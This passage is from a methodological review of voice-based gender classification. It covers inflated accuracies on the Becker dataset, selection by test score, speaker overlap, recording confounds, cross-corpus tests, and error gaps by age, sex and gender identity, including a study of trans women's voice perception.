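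Logistic regression did far worse here than the 97% to 98% that Gevin and Becker got. Tholeti and colleagues trained it by gradient descent and don't mention scaling the features. Unscaled features could account for the difference. Mean pitch, in kilohertz, never exceeds 0.24, while kurtosis goes up to 1,310. In Gevin's regression, the weight on mean pitch was −162, and gradient descent on unscaled features may stop long before reaching a weight that large. Gevin used a standard statistical routine that is largely unaffected by the units. The logistic regression that the MLP beat by seven points was therefore probably badly trained.

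Two other studies report higher accuracies for neural networks. *Gender Determination Using Voice Data* gives an average of 97.9% over ten rounds, each holding out a different tenth of the 3,168 recordings. *Enhancing Forensic Audio Transcription with Neural Network-Based Speaker Diarization and Gender Classification*, by Ullah, Asghar and colleagues, reports 98.63% with a single hidden layer, also over ten rounds. Across all these papers, neural networks score between 96.7% and 98.6%, and properly trained logistic regressions between 97.2% and 98%. Any advantage for the neural networks is at most about a percentage point.

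The abstract of the paper by Ullah and colleagues gives a misleading idea of the data. They wanted to improve transcripts of police interviews by using gender to tell two speakers apart, and they write in the abstract that the 20 features come from "real forensic audio data". But in the methods section they describe 3,168 voice samples, cite Becker's dataset as the source, and state that they trained the network on nothing else. Those recordings are read sentences, rhythmic syllables and volunteers' contributions, and none are police interviews.

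The methods section also lists formants and intensity among the features, but Becker's table has no column for either. The formants don't seem to come from the separate test clips, since the plots of those clips' features show the same 20 columns, with the highest pitch again just below 280 Hz.

Ullah and colleagues did, however, do something that the other papers on this dataset did not. They tested the network on recordings from outside the table. On clips from which they had removed silence and overlapping speech, accuracy was 94.4%. They then cut six conversations between a man and a woman into consecutive three-second pieces, without cleaning them up:

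| Conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Easy 02 | 94.1% |
| Easy 06 | 88.4% |
| Medium 09 | 88.9% |
| Medium 10 | 82.4% |
| Hard 08 | 81.0% |
| Hard 09 | 84.2% |

The average accuracy is 86.5%, so the error rate is about ten times that in the tests on Becker's own recordings. Part of the increase has little to do with voices, because a three-second piece can contain both speakers or mostly silence, and then neither label is clearly right. The cleaned clips avoid this problem, but the error rate on them was still 5.6%, four times the 1.4% on Becker's recordings. These figures are more informative than the 98.63% accuracy for someone who wants to use such a classifier on real conversations.

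### Choosing a model by its test score

Buyukyilmaz and Cibikdiken tried several loss functions and kept the one with the best performance and accuracy. They don't say whether they compared them on the validation or the test recordings. If they used the test recordings, the reported 96.74% is slightly too high.

The reason is that a test score is partly luck. Take five networks that would each classify 96% of new voices correctly. On any particular test set, some will score above 96% and others below, depending on which recordings happen to be in it. A developer who reports only the highest of the five scores reports the luckiest network. The expected excess is roughly

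c × √(a(1 − a) / n)

where a is the true accuracy, n is the number of test recordings, and c is the average highest value among k random draws from a standard normal distribution, k being the number of networks. For five networks c is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54. With a true accuracy of 96%, this gives:

| Test recordings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 317 | +1.3 points | +1.7 points |
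| 634 | +0.9 points | +1.2 points |
| 951 | +0.7 points | +1.0 points |
| 3,168 | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |

These figures assume that the networks' errors are independent. In practice, the networks tend to fail on the same difficult voices, so their scores are correlated and the excess is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large.

Choosing among a handful of loss functions probably added less than half a point to the accuracy of the 2016 network, which was tested on all 3,168 recordings. That doesn't change the conclusion that the network classifies these recordings well, but it is larger than the 0.1-point difference between the network's accuracy and that of the MLP by Tholeti and colleagues.

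Buyukyilmaz and Cibikdiken also kept the weights from the round with the highest accuracy and used them on a website where people could upload recordings. This didn't affect the 96.74%, which is the average of all five rounds. But the chosen round's accuracy would overstate how well the website works.

Making every choice without the test set avoids the problem. Gevin chose the eight features using only the training data, so that choice didn't inflate their 97.6% accuracy. It's harder to rule out inflation from Becker's 280 Hz limit, because Becker introduced it after seeing the original test results. The 27-point rise for logistic regression is too large to be luck, but a one-point difference between two classifiers on the new features could be.

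Selection can also happen across papers. Tholeti and colleagues describe earlier work by Jadav in which tuning a support vector machine raised its test accuracy on this dataset from 91% to 97%. Anyone who starts from settings that worked well for others on the same 3,168 recordings benefits from choices those recordings have already influenced, even if they have never used their own test set before.

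## Repeated speakers and confounded recordings in test data

Picking the best of several networks by their test scores usually adds about a percentage point to the reported accuracy. Testing a network on speakers who also appear in its training data can add far more. The Becker dataset doesn't identify its speakers, so nobody can rule out this overlap from the table alone.

### Recognising the speaker instead of the gender

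A random split assigns each recording to the training or test set regardless of who is speaking. If people have several recordings each, almost everyone in the test set is also in the training set. Suppose a woman has five recordings and 80% of all recordings go into the training set. If one of her recordings is in the test set, the chance that the other four are too is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600.

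All of a speaker's recordings have the same gender label, so a network can match a test recording to a voice from training and repeat that voice's label without having learned how men's and women's voices differ. This works for any label that stays fixed for each person. A network trained to predict whether speakers were born on an even or an odd day of the month could score close to 100% on a random split of the recordings but would score about 50% on new people.

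Suppose the network recognises the speaker in a share s of the test recordings and gets all of those right. On the rest it has accuracy a, the same as on new speakers. Then

measured accuracy = s + (1 − s)a

With a = 90% and s = 0.8, the test accuracy is 98%. Overlap can raise test accuracy by at most the true error rate, 1 − a, so it adds fewer points for gender than for tasks where classifiers are close to guessing. But in this example the network's error rate is 10% on new people, five times the 2% measured on the test.

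### Random splits compared with speaker-disjoint splits

In a speaker-disjoint split, no speaker appears in both the training and the test set. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how such splits affect the detection of depression from speech. Their task resembles gender classification because each person in their data has a single label.

They cut interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed, into 6,545 segments. They then picked 38 people at random and put half of each person's segments, 714 in all, in the test set. The first training set had the 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. For the second, they replaced 714 of those with the test speakers' remaining segments. The test set and the amount of training data stayed the same, so any large difference in accuracy should come from having the same speakers in training and test data.

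| Model | New speakers | Overlapping speakers | Speaker identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec, fixed | 54.1% | 76.8% | 95.9% |
| wav2vec, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| wav2vec with all layers, fixed | 64.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% |
| wav2vec with all layers, fine-tuned | 70.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| XLS-R and acoustic features, fixed | 57.3% | 62.3% | 8.3% |
| XLS-R and acoustic features, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 67.0% | 4.6% |

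Wav2vec and XLS-R are pretrained speech models, and fine-tuning means training adjusts them too. The last column shows speaker identification accuracy after training with overlap. Guessing would give 2.6%.

One model fine-tuned to detect depression was 97.7% accurate on speakers who were also in its training data and 58.7% accurate on new speakers. About 70% of the 189 speakers weren't depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would probably have been more accurate on new speakers.

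The two models that were bad at identifying speakers gained only 5 to 8 points from the overlap, while the others gained 12 to 39. The fixed wav2vec models identified speakers slightly better than the fine-tuned ones but gained less. Features that reveal the speaker therefore make the shortcut possible, but how much a classifier uses it depends on how much of the model is adjusted in training. Yeh and colleagues also penalised features that reveal the speaker. In the first fine-tuned model, this cut speaker identification from 91% to 67% but raised accuracy on new people only to 62.4%.

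In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared speaker overlap with another leak, computing the averages for feature scaling from the training and test sets together. Speaker overlap raised the F1 score for depression from 0.628 to 0.856 in Mandarin and from 0.481 to 0.747 in English. The scaling leak added less than 0.001, though developers should still avoid it. Some of the gain from speaker overlap may come from repeated audio, because the researchers cut the interviews into three-second pieces that each share half their length with the next.

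Sha, Qualter and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Detection*, re-examined 25 studies of depression and speech and found that 12 had leaked test data into training or were at high risk of it, mostly through repeated speakers. In their own experiment with a nearest-neighbour classifier, speaker overlap between training and test data raised the share of depressed people detected from 42% to 60%. Overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 67%, because most people in the data weren't depressed. When one class is rare, a developer who looks only at overall accuracy can miss the effect of overlap.

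### Overlap can change which classifier looks best

Gmyrek, Libal and Hossa (2025), in *The Impact of Training Strategies on Overfitting in Vowel Classification*, tested an MLP much like those used to classify gender, with 14 cepstral coefficients as inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. They cut recordings of 37 Polish men into 118,390 frames and trained several classifiers to tell six vowels apart. In one version they split the frames at random into training and test sets, and in the other they trained on 24 men and tested on the remaining 13. They repeated each version ten times.

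| Classifier | Random split | Speaker-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 99.5% | 77.5% |
| Support vector machine | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| MLP | 92.8% | 79.8% |
| Random forest | 92.6% | 82.8% |
| 51 nearest neighbours | 91.8% | 82.5% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 85.9% | 81.1% |

Recognising the man isn't enough to identify the vowel, because every man pronounces all six. But with a random split, a classifier can match a test frame to the same man's pronunciation of the same vowel, or even to the neighbouring frame, which shares 20 of its 30 milliseconds. The nearest-neighbour classifier does this, and it ranks first by a wide margin with a random split but last on new speakers. The MLP drops from third place in the table to fifth. This is another reason to distrust rankings of classifiers on the Becker dataset, where the differences are often less than a point.

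For emotion recognition, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, retrained seven models from five papers under both kinds of split. Accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points lower on new speakers. The largest drop was on a collection with four speakers. The speaker-disjoint split leaves at most three of them to train on, so part of that drop must come from the tiny training set. But one model's accuracy fell by 31 points on a collection with 107 speakers.

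Some of the original papers also leaked training data into their test sets by adding altered copies of recordings, for example at a different pitch, before splitting their datasets. The test sets then contained altered copies of training recordings. *Benchmarking data leakage and generalization in audio classification* (2026) examined this leak in a collection of city noises. Careless splitting and copying inflated accuracy by up to 25%, even though there were no speakers to recognise, only clips from the same source recordings.

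Speaker overlap between training and test data doesn't always affect accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) reports 92.5% accuracy with a random split of Speech Commands, a collection of single spoken words, and 93.1% on unseen speakers, a difference well within chance variation. The speaker-disjoint split had 2,112 speakers, which was probably enough for the network to learn what the words have in common across voices. Knowing who is speaking also doesn't reveal the word.

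No published experiment appears to compare gender classification with and without speaker overlap between training and test data. Results on new speakers do limit how much overlap could help. With pitch and MFCCs, Levitan and colleagues got 95.2% on callers who were absent from training, so overlap could have added at most 4.8 points. A linear layer on the internal activity of Gemma-4-12B was almost perfect on new speakers, so overlap could have added almost nothing.

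The best clue to how much repeated speakers inflate accuracy on the Becker dataset comes from a network that Ullah and colleagues tested on outside recordings. Its error rate was about four points higher on the cleaned outside clips than on the Becker data. That difference reflects unfamiliar recording conditions as well as unfamiliar speakers, so a reasonable guess is that repeated speakers inflate the accuracy of MLPs on the Becker data by one to four points.

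### How 1,440 recordings can count as 27

Repeated speakers also make a test less precise, even if none of them appear in the training data. RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech, has 1,440 recordings of 24 people. If a classifier mistakes one of the women for a man, it will probably do so in most of her 60 recordings, so testing on all of them gives little more information than testing on a few.

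The effective sample size is the number of independent recordings that would give an equally precise estimate of accuracy:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of recordings, m is the number per speaker, and r is the correlation between the results (right or wrong) for two recordings of the same speaker. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which is σ²/n for n independent results with variance σ². If each result has correlation r with m − 1 others, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large.

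For RAVDESS, a correlation of r = 0.9 gives 1,440 / (1 + 59 × 0.9) = 26.6. The table shows other values of r, with the approximate margin of error for a measured accuracy of 95%.

| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,440 | 1.1 points |
| 0.1 | 209 | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 47 | 6.2 points |
| 0.9 | 27 | 8.3 points |
| 1 | 24 | 8.7 points |

In gender classification, the correlation is likely to be high when errors come from lasting traits, such as a woman's low pitch, and lower when they come from passing noise. A developer can estimate the correlation from how much accuracy varies between speakers. Another option is to skip the formula and repeatedly draw random sets of speakers, rather than recordings, recomputing the accuracy each time.

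Recording the same people more often barely increases the effective sample size. With a within-speaker correlation of 0.5, doubling the recordings per speaker from 60 to 120 raises it from 47.2 to 47.6, whereas doubling the number of speakers would double it.

*Improving Speaker Gender Detection by Combining Pitch and SDC* (2024) reports 99.44% accuracy on RAVDESS. That figure is based on at most 24 speakers, regardless of how the recordings were split. A classifier that always fails on one person in ten would still have an 8% chance of making no errors on 24 randomly chosen people.

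Small samples also give researchers more chances to publish a lucky result. *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, by Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, examined 77 studies that used speech to detect dementia and milder cognitive problems. Reported accuracy fell by four percentage points for each unit of log sample size, or about nine points for a tenfold larger sample if the logarithm is natural. More data should make classifiers better, so they attribute the decline to overfitting and the tendency to publish only good results. Nobody seems to have done the same analysis for gender classification.

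### Splitting by speaker

Keeping speakers separate across the training and test sets is easy when the recordings are labelled by speaker. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) uses StratifiedGroupKFold, a standard routine that keeps all of a person's clips together while giving each part of the data a similar mix of labels. The validation set also needs its own speakers, because otherwise early stopping may select a network that has memorised voices.

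Hechmi and colleagues also used the same number of VoxCeleb recordings from each speaker, so that a few celebrities with many clips wouldn't dominate the result. They trained their embedding networks on 1,251 people who were in neither the training set nor the test set of the gender classifier. An embedding network trained to distinguish the test speakers may represent them better than it represents new speakers. Developers who start from someone else's pretrained model often can't check whether it was trained on their test speakers.

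Speaker identifiers can also be wrong. A volunteer who registers twice counts as two people and may appear in both the training and test sets. Comparing speaker embeddings across the two sets will find some of these cases, but it will also flag relatives and other people who sound alike.

Even a perfect speaker-disjoint split leaves RAVDESS with only 24 speakers. It also doesn't remove any differences other than voice between the men's recordings and the women's.

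### When the corpus gives away the label

Suppose a developer combines two corpora (collections of recordings) of equal size, made with different microphones. Corpus A is 90% male and corpus B is 90% female. A network that detects only the microphone, and labels every speaker in A male and every speaker in B female, scores 90%. It also scores 90% on new speakers, because they used the same microphones, but it misclassifies every woman in A and every man in B.

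In practice a network would probably combine the microphone with the voice. Take average pitches of 123 Hz for men and 189 Hz for women, as in the smoking study, and a standard deviation of 28.5 Hz for both. With pitch alone, the best cut-off is 156 Hz and accuracy is 88%. If the network also knows the corpus, then in A a voice must look nine times as likely to be a woman's as a man's before "female" is the better answer. This moves the cut-off by

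28.5² × ln 9 / (189 − 123) = 27 Hz

to 183 Hz in A, and to 129 Hz in B. Accuracy on the combined test set rises to 94%, so the confound looks like an improvement. But the network now mislabels 42% of the women in A, compared with 12% before. On new recordings made with A's microphone, half of them of women, its accuracy would be 78%.

Confounds in real data are often weaker. In the talk radio collection, the reported share of women was about five percentage points higher in telephone speech than in studio speech. If that difference is real, the best cut-offs for telephone and studio speech, calculated with the same formula, are only 3 Hz apart.

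### Microphone, codec, speaking style, language and age

MFCCs depend on the microphone as well as the voice. If a laboratory records the men one month and the women the next with a different microphone, a classifier can predict the label perfectly from the microphone's effect on the MFCCs. Recording the two groups in different rooms or at different distances from the microphone can cause the same problem.

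A codec, the method of compressing sound for storage or transmission, can discard high frequencies or add distortions. A telephone recording converted to a higher sampling rate is still identifiable as one because its spectrum stays nearly empty above 4,000 Hz. A network could learn to associate this near-absence of high frequencies with whichever gender is more common among the callers.

Speaking style and age can also serve as shortcuts. If most of the men in a collection are old, a classifier may learn to treat hoarseness as a sign of a male speaker. But style and age also change the voice, so they can make a test easier or harder. Based on the averages in the German survey of conversational and classroom voices, the pitch gap between women and men would be 86 Hz in a collection where women lecture and men chat, and 39 Hz if the roles were reversed.

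Acted emotion also makes the task harder. In *Speech-based Age and Gender Prediction with Transformers*, Burkhardt, Wagner and colleagues (2023) tested a classifier on a German collection of acted emotional speech. Its accuracy, averaged over the two genders, was 96.0% on the full collection and 100% on the neutral recordings alone. They also point out that TIMIT contains mainly young adults. Men's and women's pitches differ most at that age, so a high score on TIMIT may not hold for older people.

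Languages differ in their sounds, and typical pitch varies by country. Using the twenty countries in the review that Lennes and Toivola cite, a developer who took women from the country with the highest female average pitch and men from the country with the lowest male average would get a gap of 154 Hz. Taking women from the country with the lowest female average and men from the country with the highest male average would give a gap of 48 Hz.

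### Looking for a confound within the data

The easiest check is to compute accuracy separately for men and women within each corpus. In the example with two microphones, this would reveal the 42% error rate among women in A. However, the check requires enough people in the rare groups, and developers can only group recordings by properties they have thought of.

Another check is to train the same kind of classifier to predict the corpus instead of the gender. If it succeeds, the features contain the shortcut. Raj and colleagues found, for instance, that x-vectors contain information about the recording session. The test can mislead when the corpora differ in their share of women. In the example, a perfect gender classifier would predict the corpus correctly 90% of the time without any information about the microphone. Running the test on men only, and then on women only, avoids this problem.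 Even then, accurate predictions show that the shortcut exists, but not that the gender classifier uses it.

Classifying only the silent parts of a recording comes closer to separating the effects of the recording from those of the voice. In fake speech detection, *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) found that the length of the silence alone was a strong clue to whether the speech was real. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a fuller version for medical speech recordings, in which software removes the speech, joins what remains, and passes it to the classifier. The study also classified recordings from their first second alone, which in most of its datasets contained little or no speech from the participant, and it ran every test with and without noise reduction.

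A gender classifier can score well on silence even if the recordings aren't confounded, because pauses contain breaths, and Solanki and colleagues' classifiers did well above chance on breathing alone. Removing audible breaths along with the speech would make the test more convincing. A score of 50% doesn't rule out a confound either, since some codecs distort speech but leave no trace in the pauses.

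If a developer knows what the confound is, matching can remove it. Suppose each corpus in the example has 1,000 recordings. Corpus A has 100 women and B has 100 men, so a matched set has 100 men and 100 women from each corpus, and the developer discards 1,600 of the 2,000 recordings. The developer can instead keep every recording and count each of the 200 rare ones nine times. This gives about the same precision as 720 equally weighted recordings, by the usual formula (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each recording's weight.

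Matching on several properties quickly shrinks the usable data. Burkhardt and colleagues balanced their TIMIT test set by age and gender, which left 38 of the collection's 630 speakers. Matching also can't remove a difference that nobody documented, such as how far people sat from the microphone.

### Testing on a different corpus

A cross-corpus test draws recordings from a collection not used in training. If the confound exists only in the training corpus, accuracy should fall. The drop can be large in other tasks. *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets* (2025) reports on detecting dysarthria, a group of disorders that impair the muscles used for speech. Accuracy was 79.6% within one dataset and 51.1% on another, but the datasets also covered different illnesses, which may explain part of the drop.

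Burkhardt and colleagues trained a gender classifier only on German telephone speech and compared it with one trained on four collections. Its possible outputs were "female", "male" and "child". On German recordings from Common Voice, the German-trained classifier was about one percentage point less accurate than the other. On TIMIT and VoxCeleb2, it was more than ten points less accurate and was especially inaccurate for women.

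Telephone speech alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, because Common Voice isn't telephone speech either. But the Common Voice recordings were in German, like the training data, while TIMIT is in English. The model was also pretrained on 600 hours of Common Voice, though without gender labels, which may have made those recordings easier to classify. The classifier used for comparison was trained on about twice as many labelled recordings. The experiment shows that a voice gender classifier can lose ten points on unfamiliar recordings, but not which difference is responsible.

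Levitan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of language, because both of their collections were telephone speech. They trained five classifiers on pitch statistics from two seconds of either English or German speech and tested them on 18,106 German recordings.

| Classifier | Trained on German | Trained on English | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 91.7% | 91.9% | +0.2 |
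| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 92.1% | −0.2 |
| Random forest | 93.0% | 92.0% | −1.0 |
| AdaBoost | 92.9% | 91.0% | −1.9 |
| Text classifier on rounded pitch values | 92.4% | 89.5% | −2.9 |

The English training set had only about 3,600 recordings, compared with 28,000 for German, and most of the English data came from men, which was not true of the German test set. The two simplest classifiers still did about as well as when trained on German. The others lost between one and three points, perhaps because they had fitted details of the English recordings more closely. So a change of language makes little difference if the features are pitch statistics. This may not hold for MFCCs or embeddings, which contain more information about the sounds of a language.

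Kacamarga, Cenggoro and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with an MLP in *Analysis of Acoustic Features in Gender Identification Model*. They computed 20 acoustic features from English and Indonesian telephone speech, trained the network only on English and evaluated it on both languages. They also compared which features mattered most in each language. Their abstract doesn't give the accuracies, so Levitan and colleagues' results remain the better guide to how well such classifiers transfer.

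"Cross-lingual" doesn't always refer to a test of this kind. Jhajharia, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Cross-lingual deep learning model for gender detection*, report 98.11% accuracy in a "cross-lingual setup" with English, German and Hindi collections. If they pooled the three collections before splitting them, the network was trained on every test language, and the figure doesn't measure accuracy on new languages. The English and German collections also have only 34 speakers in total.

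Some cross-corpus results are good. *SPIRE-SIES* (2023), which describes a collection of Indian English speech, used an existing classifier to check the genders that volunteers had stated. The classifier disagreed with the volunteers in 1,478 of 37,357 cases, or 4.0%. A closer look at these cases supported the volunteers, so the errors were the classifier's. The volunteers were mostly in their early twenties, so, as with TIMIT, the result may not hold for older people.

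A classifier that does well on one outside corpus may do worse on another, and the two corpora may define their labels differently. A classifier trained on perceived gender can lose accuracy on self-reported labels even if the recordings are otherwise alike. Cross-corpus tests also can't reveal a confound that the training and test corpora share. Male voices clearly outnumber female voices in the telephone service calls, the TED talks and the radio collection's studio speech. A network that learned from any one of these to label ambiguous voices male would still score well on the other two.

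## Error rates by sex, age and gender identity

Most voices are easy to classify, so a network can label every ambiguous voice "male" and still have high overall accuracy. Most of the people it misclassifies then have ambiguous voices, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show who they are.

### How 98% can hide 60%

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 speakers, ten of whom belong to a small group. The classifier is right about six of the ten and 974 of the other 990. Its accuracy is 98% overall but 60% for the small group. If it had misclassified all ten, its overall accuracy would still have been 97.4%.

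Computing accuracy separately for each group reveals the problem. The accuracy gap, which is one group's accuracy minus another's, is 98.4 − 60 = 38.4 percentage points here.

A classifier can be equally accurate for two age groups and still mislabel women more often than men in one of them. For example, a test might include 100 women and 100 men under 50, and the same numbers over 50. If the classifier correctly labels 95 of the younger women, 95 of the younger men, 91 of the older women and 99 of the older men, its accuracy is 95% in both age groups, but older women are nine times as likely as older men to be mislabeled.

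Equalised odds is a stricter criterion that rules this out. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, define it for speech systems in general. For a gender classifier, it requires that

P(output "female" | label y, group g)

be the same in every group g, both for speakers labelled "female" and for speakers labelled "male". The older and younger speakers in the example violate it, because the classifier outputs "female" for 91% of the older women and 95% of the younger ones. Equalised odds can't compare women with men, since each of those groups contains only one label. For that comparison, the accuracy gap is the natural measure.

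Demographic parity, another common criterion, requires the classifier to output "female" equally often in every group. It suits hiring decisions better than gender classification. Suppose half of the callers with one accent are women, but only 30% of those with another. A classifier that outputs "female" for 95% of women and 3% of men in both groups satisfies equalised odds, yet it outputs "female" for 49% of the first group and 31% of the second. Lin and colleagues note that when the proportion of women differs between groups, no classifier that is at all informative can satisfy both criteria.

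They also propose that labels should reflect the intended concept equally well in every group. Labels assigned by ear don't do this for gender identity, so a classifier can satisfy equalised odds on such labels and still misgender trans speakers far more often than others.

### No errors among 14 speakers

Small groups make error rates hard to measure. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors among n independent speakers is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

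| Speakers, all classified correctly | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 66 | 4.4% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

MAGES, one of the few collections made with queer speakers in mind, has 14 speakers. A classifier that got all 14 right could still be wrong about nearly one in five people like them. Many studies have even fewer speakers from the group being studied. For example, *Effects of Linguistic Context and Intonation on Vocal Gender Perception* compares an AI model with six listeners on 12 speakers, four of them trans women.

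As with RAVDESS, more recordings of the same few people would help little.

### Women with low voices

In several tests on the Becker dataset, classifiers made more errors on women than on men. Larger datasets often show the same gap. *Overlapped speech and gender detection with WavLM pre-trained features* (2022) reports 97.8% accuracy for men and 92.1% for women, even after most of the imbalance between men and women was removed from the data.

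The errors were concentrated among low-pitched female voices. Accuracy was 96.8% for women's segments in the middle of the pitch range but 76.9% for the lowest 5%, whose measured pitch was about 109 Hz or less. Accuracy was still 96.4% for the highest-pitched 5% of men's segments.

Women rarely speak below 109 Hz for long, so some of the lowest segments probably contain creaky voice or octave errors by the pitch tracker. An octave error changes the measured pitch but not the sound the classifier worked from. If women's voices of ordinary pitch were put in the lowest group by mistake, accuracy for women who do speak that low may be worse than 76.9%.

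Recording conditions can also affect the gap, so a classifier with no gap on studio speech could have one on phone calls. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that telephone codecs degrade women's speech more than men's. They recommend adding the same realistic noise or distortion to every group's recordings and measuring the gap again.

### From age 20 to over 65

In *Voice Passing*, Doukhan, Devauchelle and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy by age while developing a tool for trans women who are training their voices. They trained about 200 MLPs, with one to four hidden layers, on x-vectors from different speech collections. They then tested the MLPs on French television and radio speech from 122 women and 165 men who were not in the training collections.

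The table shows results for the version with the best overall accuracy. Doukhan and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the accuracies for men and women, which is slightly below the ordinary average when the two differ. They also report the gap, which is the accuracy for men minus the accuracy for women. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Age | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Men | Women |
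|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–35 | 99.3% | −1.0 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| 36–50 | 98.6% | −0.6 | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| 51–65 | 98.2% | +3.1 | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| Over 65 | 96.0% | +4.3 | 98.2% | 93.9% |

Women were misclassified less often than men up to age 50 and more often after that. Their error rate rose from about 0.2% to 6.1%, while men's was 1.2% in the youngest group and 1.8% in the oldest.

Women's and men's typical pitches move closer together with age, which explains why classification gets harder. But older men's pitch also moves towards women's, so pitch alone doesn't explain why nearly all the additional errors were on women. Perhaps the training data had fewer older women than older men.

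The exact size of the change is uncertain because each age group had only about 30 women, if the test speakers were spread evenly. If the classifier tends to get either all of a woman's recordings right or all of them wrong, the margin of error for the oldest women is about eight percentage points.

An overall gap near zero can also hide larger gaps within age groups. An MLP trained only on French Common Voice had an overall gap of 0.1 points, the smallest of any model in the study. Its gaps within the four age groups were −2.1, −3.2, +2.5 and +2.7 points, which largely cancelled out. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% in the youngest group to 90.3% in the oldest.

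### Boys and girls

Before puberty, the acoustic differences between boys' and girls' voices are small. *Automated Sex Classification of Children's Voices and Changes in Differentiating Factors* (Chen, Togneri and colleagues, 2022) analysed recordings of about 1,100 American children aged 5 to 15. At age five, the girls' mean pitch was 0.3 standard deviations above the boys'. If pitch is normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify only 56% of children correctly. At 13, the difference was 2.2 standard deviations, and the same method would classify 86% correctly.

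Each year of age had its own classifier, trained on 94 acoustic features that included estimates of vocal tract length. The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For girls, precision is the share of children the classifier labels "girl" who are girls, and recall is the share of girls it labels "girl".

| Age | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
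| 7 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 13 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 14 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A single classifier for ages 5 to 8 averaged only 0.71. Chen and colleagues suggest that older girls and younger boys sound alike, so mixing ages makes girls and boys harder to tell apart. A program often won't have a child's age, so the lower figure is more realistic.

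The scores for the youngest children are probably too high. Each child contributed dozens of samples, and the paper doesn't report whether the five-fold test procedure kept each child's samples in the same fold. If samples from one child were used for both training and testing, the classifier could have relied partly on recognising individual children. That would help explain why it scored higher on five-year-olds, whose voices differ little by sex, than on seven-year-olds.

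The same doubt applies to the much higher accuracies in a later study, *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). It used features from wav2vec models pretrained on adult speech and reached 98.2% accuracy on children aged 6 to 11. The dataset has 5,180 recordings of only 76 children, and the paper describes a 70/30 split without specifying whether the same child could appear in both parts.

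On 129 test recordings from a British collection of children aged 4 to 14, Sinha and colleagues reached 95.0% accuracy with features from pretrained models, compared with 87.6% with MFCCs. They compared four models, up to 25 layers in each and several ways of compressing the features, and they describe no separate validation set. Choosing the best of so many versions by test score could easily add a few points to the accuracy. Features from pretrained models seem to beat MFCCs on children, but 98% is not a credible estimate for new speakers who haven't reached puberty.

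### Forty-one voices and 57 listeners

Doukhan and colleagues wanted their tool to predict how strangers would hear a voice. They recorded 12 cisgender women, 8 cisgender men and 21 trans women, aged 20 to 69, reading a fable in French for about 39 seconds. The trans women had all had voice therapy supervised by one of the researchers, and none had had surgery on the vocal folds or larynx.

The team then asked 57 people, recruited through mailing lists and social media, to identify the gender of each voice. They could answer "female", "male" or "I don't know". The researchers didn't mention that some speakers were transgender, and they asked for each speaker's age to draw attention away from gender.

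| Speakers | "Female" | "Male" | "I don't know" | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender women | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 3.4 s |
| Cisgender men | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 3.7 s |
| Trans women | 47.6% | 47.4% | 5.0% | 6.2 s |

Listeners split almost evenly on the trans women's voices as a group, but largely agreed on some individual voices. Doukhan and colleagues scored each voice by the percentage of answers that were "female", counting each "I don't know" as half a "female" answer. Some trans women scored near 0, some near 100 and others in between. Listeners took longest to judge voices that scored near 50.

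To predict these percentages, each classifier processed the recording in overlapping windows of about 1.5 seconds. The researchers averaged its outputs and converted the average into a percentage with a calibration curve that could rise or stay level but never fall. They measured the fit by the share of variation explained:

R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

where v is a voice's percentage from the listeners, v̂ is the prediction and v̄ is the average percentage. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and always predicting the average gives 0.

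| Predictor | R², cisgender speakers | R², trans women |
|---|---|---|
| Vocal tract length | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Pitch | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Pitch and tract length | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Earlier open-source classifier | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Best network without speaker embeddings | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| MLP, all training data | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| MLP, French Common Voice only | 1.00 | 0.94 |

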